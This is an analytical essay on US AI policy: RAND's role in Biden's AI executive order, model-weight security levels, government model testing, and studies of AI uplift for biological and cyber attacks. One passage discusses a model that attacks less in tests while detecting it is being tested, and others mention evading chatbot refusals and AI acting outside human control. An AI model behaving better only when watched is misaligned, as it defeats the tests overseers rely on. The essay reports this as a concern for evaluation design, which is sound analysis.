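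Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, gave the main argument for limits in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. He pointed out that once a developer publishes a model in full, nobody can stop it from spreading. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can correct it or switch the model off, but it can't do either to copies of published weights that others hold. This seems to me to outweigh the benefits Delangue described if a model really could help someone start a pandemic, but not for other models.

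American limits would also have a narrower effect now that the best open-weight models are Chinese, because a US licensing requirement would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model.

### How much did RAND shape the order?

Six weeks after Biden signed the order, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting duties. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had given RAND $16 million in 2023, partly for work on the risks of advanced AI. Fortune (2023) recounted an earlier Politico report that the foundation was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Within weeks the House science committee wrote to NIST, the federal standards institute, with concerns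 about how research from groups such as RAND might influence NIST's work on AI safety, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023).

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Senate commerce committee, asked four agencies for details of outside staff brought in to carry out the order, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. On 13 September he wrote to Matheny in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Cruz called RAND's role "outsized" and said the order benefited large AI companies with ties to RAND. He also linked RAND to what he saw as a government campaign to censor Americans online.

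Matheny had one of those ties himself. In September 2023, Anthropic named him as one of five trustees of the body that helps to oversee the company. A year later, Cruz described him as a current trustee, but Anthropic has said that he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. He did hold the post when Biden signed the order, so the question about a conflict of interest was fair.

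According to Cruz's letter, a RAND spokesperson said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that its researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, 2025). These statements can both be true, and they leave open how much of the final text came from RAND.

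Cruz compared the order with Alstott's testimony and wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. That claim is too strong, because Alstott wanted an independent assessment of leading models, with power to hold back unsafe ones, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The order required companies to report their test results but did not give officials the power to hold back unsafe models.

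The thresholds allow a closer comparison:

| Text | Cluster | Training run | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | more than 1,000 chips | 10^27 bit operations | 100 billion parameters |
| Matheny, June 2023 | more than 1,000 chips | 10^26 operations | 100 billion parameters |
| Alstott, September 2023 | more than 10,000 chips | 10^26 operations | none |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^20 operations per second | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological data | no separate reporting threshold |

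The order and both later testimonies use the figure of 10^26. But Alstott described it as several times larger than any system yet built, and anyone looking for a round number just above existing models could have chosen it independently. The cluster thresholds differ widely. Of the three testimonies, only the April one mentions the Defense Production Act, which might suggest that it had some effect on the order. But the act was already a familiar tool, and Biden had used it for circuit boards the month before the hearing.

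Similar wording is also weak evidence because Matheny and Alstott had both recently worked on technology policy in the White House, so they and the order's drafters may have drawn on the same discussions. RAND's admission is better evidence of influence than any of these matches, but it concerns RAND's researchers and does not show that the April testimony changed anything.

The Washington Examiner obtained documents about Matheny's time in the White House in 2021 and 2022 for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). They show that he hired Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan then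 helped to design the chip export controls. He said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The documents do not cover RAND's work on the order, which came after Matheny had left government.

They do fit a strategy that Matheny had described openly. Fox News reported that in a 2017 speech to effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers, he said even "fairly junior positions" in government could have great influence. He also recommended working from outside, through contractors and think tanks. As the Washington Examiner noted, donors often support people who already agree with them, so the grants need not have changed anyone's opinion. But they can still distort a debate, because an official who hears the same advice from several institutions may take it for independent agreement when one foundation has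 paid for much of it.

The April testimony (RAND document CT-A2723-1) plays a small part in this dispute. Alstott cited Matheny's June testimony (CT-A2824-1) as an example of the work he was building on, and Cruz cited Alstott, but neither cited the April testimony. Both testimonies contain the chip and parameter thresholds, but only the June one has the figure that appears in the order, so anyone tracing the April testimony's influence has to distinguish the two.

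## Protecting models from theft and testing them for danger

Licensing would do little good if a spy could copy a model that officials had refused to release, or if officials could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Matheny therefore proposed security requirements in Pentagon contracts with AI developers and research into general ways of evaluating models.

### Why nobody can take back stolen weights

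A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to a study of how to protect weights (RAND, 2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while someone who already had the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per roughly 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights. As with a published model, the developer cannot correct or switch off a stolen copy.

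RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports that a Meta model leaked in March 2023, a month before Matheny testified, and that a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024.

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as cracking passwords or attacking outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired or breaking in with weapons. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level to match each class. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals who make a moderate effort, and level 3 criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. Level 4 should withstand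 most standard operations by the leading state hackers, and level 5 should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Each level includes the protections of those below it. At level 2 the developer keeps weights only on servers. At level 3 only a few people can use the weights, through software that makes copying hard. Level 4 adds isolated storage and a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. The limit works because a model's answers are far smaller than its weights. If the weights fill two terabytes and the connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief using all of it would need 23 days to copy them, which gives the developer time to notice. The same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of answers per second.

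Guarding a model's file does not stop distillation, in which an attacker asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The result is an imitation rather than a copy, but the attacker needs only an account to collect the answers.

RAND's feasibility scores are averages of expert opinion. The experts disagreed most about the most capable states, which are the thieves Matheny worried about. They largely agreed about amateurs and criminals, and they agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Matheny had co-written the study's interim version in 2023, so the study was not independent of him.

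Lospinoso had told the senators that methods always eventually leak. RAND later extended the five levels to what it calls algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build a model. It accepts that these insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation, but thinks developers can still make theft much less likely.

### Who would make developers protect their models

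Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The RAND researchers then described four ways to improve security at AI companies:

- Congress could pass a law under which a federal institute inspects all developers of high-risk models, tries to break into their systems and can suspend their operations.
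- The government could buy AI only from developers that meet its security standards.
- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies could regulate themselves, with government help such as intelligence on threats and vetting of staff.

Buying only from secure developers is close to what Matheny proposed. Mitch and colleagues rated it "medium" for security, because strict rules might lead developers to give up federal customers, which they can do without. They gave a "high" rating only to the law, which they thought had the best chance of stopping foreign states but would place the greatest burden on industry. These ratings are only judgments, but if they are right, Matheny's contract clause would be too weak to stop the foreign states he had in mind.

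In June 2026 the White House chose something closer to the fourth option, which the RAND researchers had rated lowest for security. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the president directed the National Security Agency (NSA) in a memorandum to partner with willing companies. The agency could run joint red-team exercises with them, help vet their staff, make data centres harder to attack and work on defences against distillation.

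Some binding requirements exist. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to provide "adequate" cybersecurity. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that covers protecting unreleased weights. Both laws leave developers a lot of room to decide how much protection is enough. The closest American counterpart to Matheny's proposal is section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which requires the Pentagon to draw up a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework binds a supplier only once the Pentagon writes it into a contract.

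### What government testers do, and what they still lack

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, is the main civilian tester of AI models in the United States. It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and tests models for abilities that matter to national security, including cyber and biological ones. It has also tested foreign models such as China's DeepSeek V4.

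The June order gave the central role to the NSA instead. According to Horizon, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark (a standard test) of cyber abilities, and NIST is only consulted. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should evaluate the models. The NSA has some of the government's best cyber specialists, but outsiders cannot check a classified test, and a cyber benchmark does not measure what a model can do in biology.

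Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models and shares its findings with companies, British officials and allied governments. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether AI agents can recreate specialised biology software whose makers had withheld some details. If they can, withholding details is a poor safeguard. In similar work at RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues found that AI agents could take the first steps in using such software, and recommended testing whether they could also design things with it (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026).

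Matheny also wanted the military's cyber red teams to keep track of AI. The NSA's joint exercises are similar, but they are meant to secure the companies' technology. The June order required the Pentagon to strengthen the defences of its own systems, a broader task than finding out what an attacker with AI could do to them.

By March 2025 RAND was putting more weight on testing and less on control. Jim Mitre, a RAND vice president, appeared before the same subcommittee, now chaired by Rounds. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript, records his discussion of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre saw five dangers: a sudden decisive weapon, a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to make weapons, AI that acts outside human control,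 and a race that sets off a war. Matheny's testimony had focused mainly on misuse, which was only one of the dangers Mitre described.

Mitre advised the government to understand the technology, look for military uses and plan for emergencies. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about guardrails, Mitre said the focus should be on benchmarks, and on regulation he said "I defer to Government". He still supported export controls and better security, but he did not ask for licensing. The politics had also changed. Rosen noted that the new administration feared guardrails would hold back innovation, and Cruz had attacked RAND's role in Biden's order six months earlier. Either might explain Mitre's caution, though he may have held different views from Matheny.

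Dan Tadross of Scale AI, which builds benchmarks, told the senators that models often score too high on public tests because the questions were in their training data. Keeping the questions secret solves this, but it doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested.

Suppose a new model attacks less often in a test than its predecessor, but more often produces text stating that it is being tested. It may be safer, or it may behave better when it detects signs that it is being watched. A tester who sees only the lower attack rate cannot tell which, so a good test result does not guarantee good behaviour in use.

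A general method would have to solve this problem and work for very different dangers. Testers can measure hacking ability by letting a model attack computers set up for the purpose, but they need human volunteers, and sometimes a laboratory, to learn whether a model helps people do dangerous biology.

### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

RAND tested this with the chatbots available in summer 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an exercise in which 12 teams of three researchers played attackers, each team in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each person could spend up to 80 hours on it.

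Four experts scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biology, and four others did the same for operations. Because an attack needs both, a plan's overall score was the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product). A plan with 9 for operations and 1 for biology scored 3, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 5.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

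The comparison was small, with only four teams working without AI. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. One of the two chatbots also refused to answer many questions.

Who was on a team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, and the two without much experience of biology or AI came last and third from last. The third team, whose members were good at getting round chatbots' refusals, scored highest of all 15. Its biology score came mainly from careful reading of published research, and its plan did not go through the full review that had lowered the other teams' scores by half a point on average.

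RAND concluded that such chatbots did not substantially increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) objected that this conclusion may have been too strong, because the exercise tested only planning. A chatbot that adds little to a written plan might still help someone who gets stuck in the laboratory. A chatbot might also improve a plan without raising the risk of an attack, if the people using it could never carry the plan out.

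In December 2025 RAND published a much more worried assessment, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which argued that earlier safety assessments had relied too much on tacit knowledge, or skill gained only through practice. Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus and reported that all three gave accurate guidance. From this they concluded that AI could already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon. But nobody followed the instructions in a laboratory, and there was no comparison group, so their evidence covers the accuracy of the models' guidance but not what a beginner could do with it.

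Two trials from February 2026 show how large that difference can be. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they worked on at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

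The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned either to a group that could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters or to a group that had only the internet.

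Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. A large benefit from the models of mid-2025 therefore looks unlikely, but a modest benefit is still plausible.

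A co-author of that trial wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in the trial had often given participants wrong advice. This helps explain the gap between such scores and the laboratory result, which many people would attribute to tacit knowledge. Models from 2026 gave correct advice more often, so the trial is weak reassurance about current models.

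Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic laboratory skills. Even a perfect trial with novices would leave out trained biologists, who start much closer to being able to make a weapon. It would also measure the average effect on a group, even though a single success could cause a pandemic. The database that Mouton and colleagues used records only 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero, among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years.

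### Cyber weapons, and whether attackers need to steal a model

Matheny's other main warning was about cyber weapons. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to Horizon, Treasury Secretary Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks on the day of the announcement. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change".

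The June order relies on defenders finding flaws before attackers do. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that works with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to scan software for flaws, check the findings and decide which fixes to release first. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must issue binding instructions that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. But Horizon notes that CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

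Matheny feared new cyber weapons that had no reliable defences. Mythos makes that fear more plausible, but a model that helps attackers find software flaws can also help the software's owners find them. The outcome depends partly on whether owners install fixes before attackers use the flaws.

His claim that attackers would most likely use a stolen American model, or one built with American technology, is harder to check. The leaks that RAND counted show that weights can be leaked, but not that anyone used them in an attack. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a state could also have stolen weights without anyone knowing.

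Attackers may not need to steal a model, because they can download an open one or pay for access to a commercial one. Better security for model weights would not prevent either.

Matheny also proposed screening customers, which could stop some people who pay for access to a model to misuse it. A developer can close an abusive customer's account, but it cannot stop attackers from using an open model they have already downloaded. Such a model may still depend on American technology, as Matheny expected, because Chinese developers have probably trained their open models on American chips.
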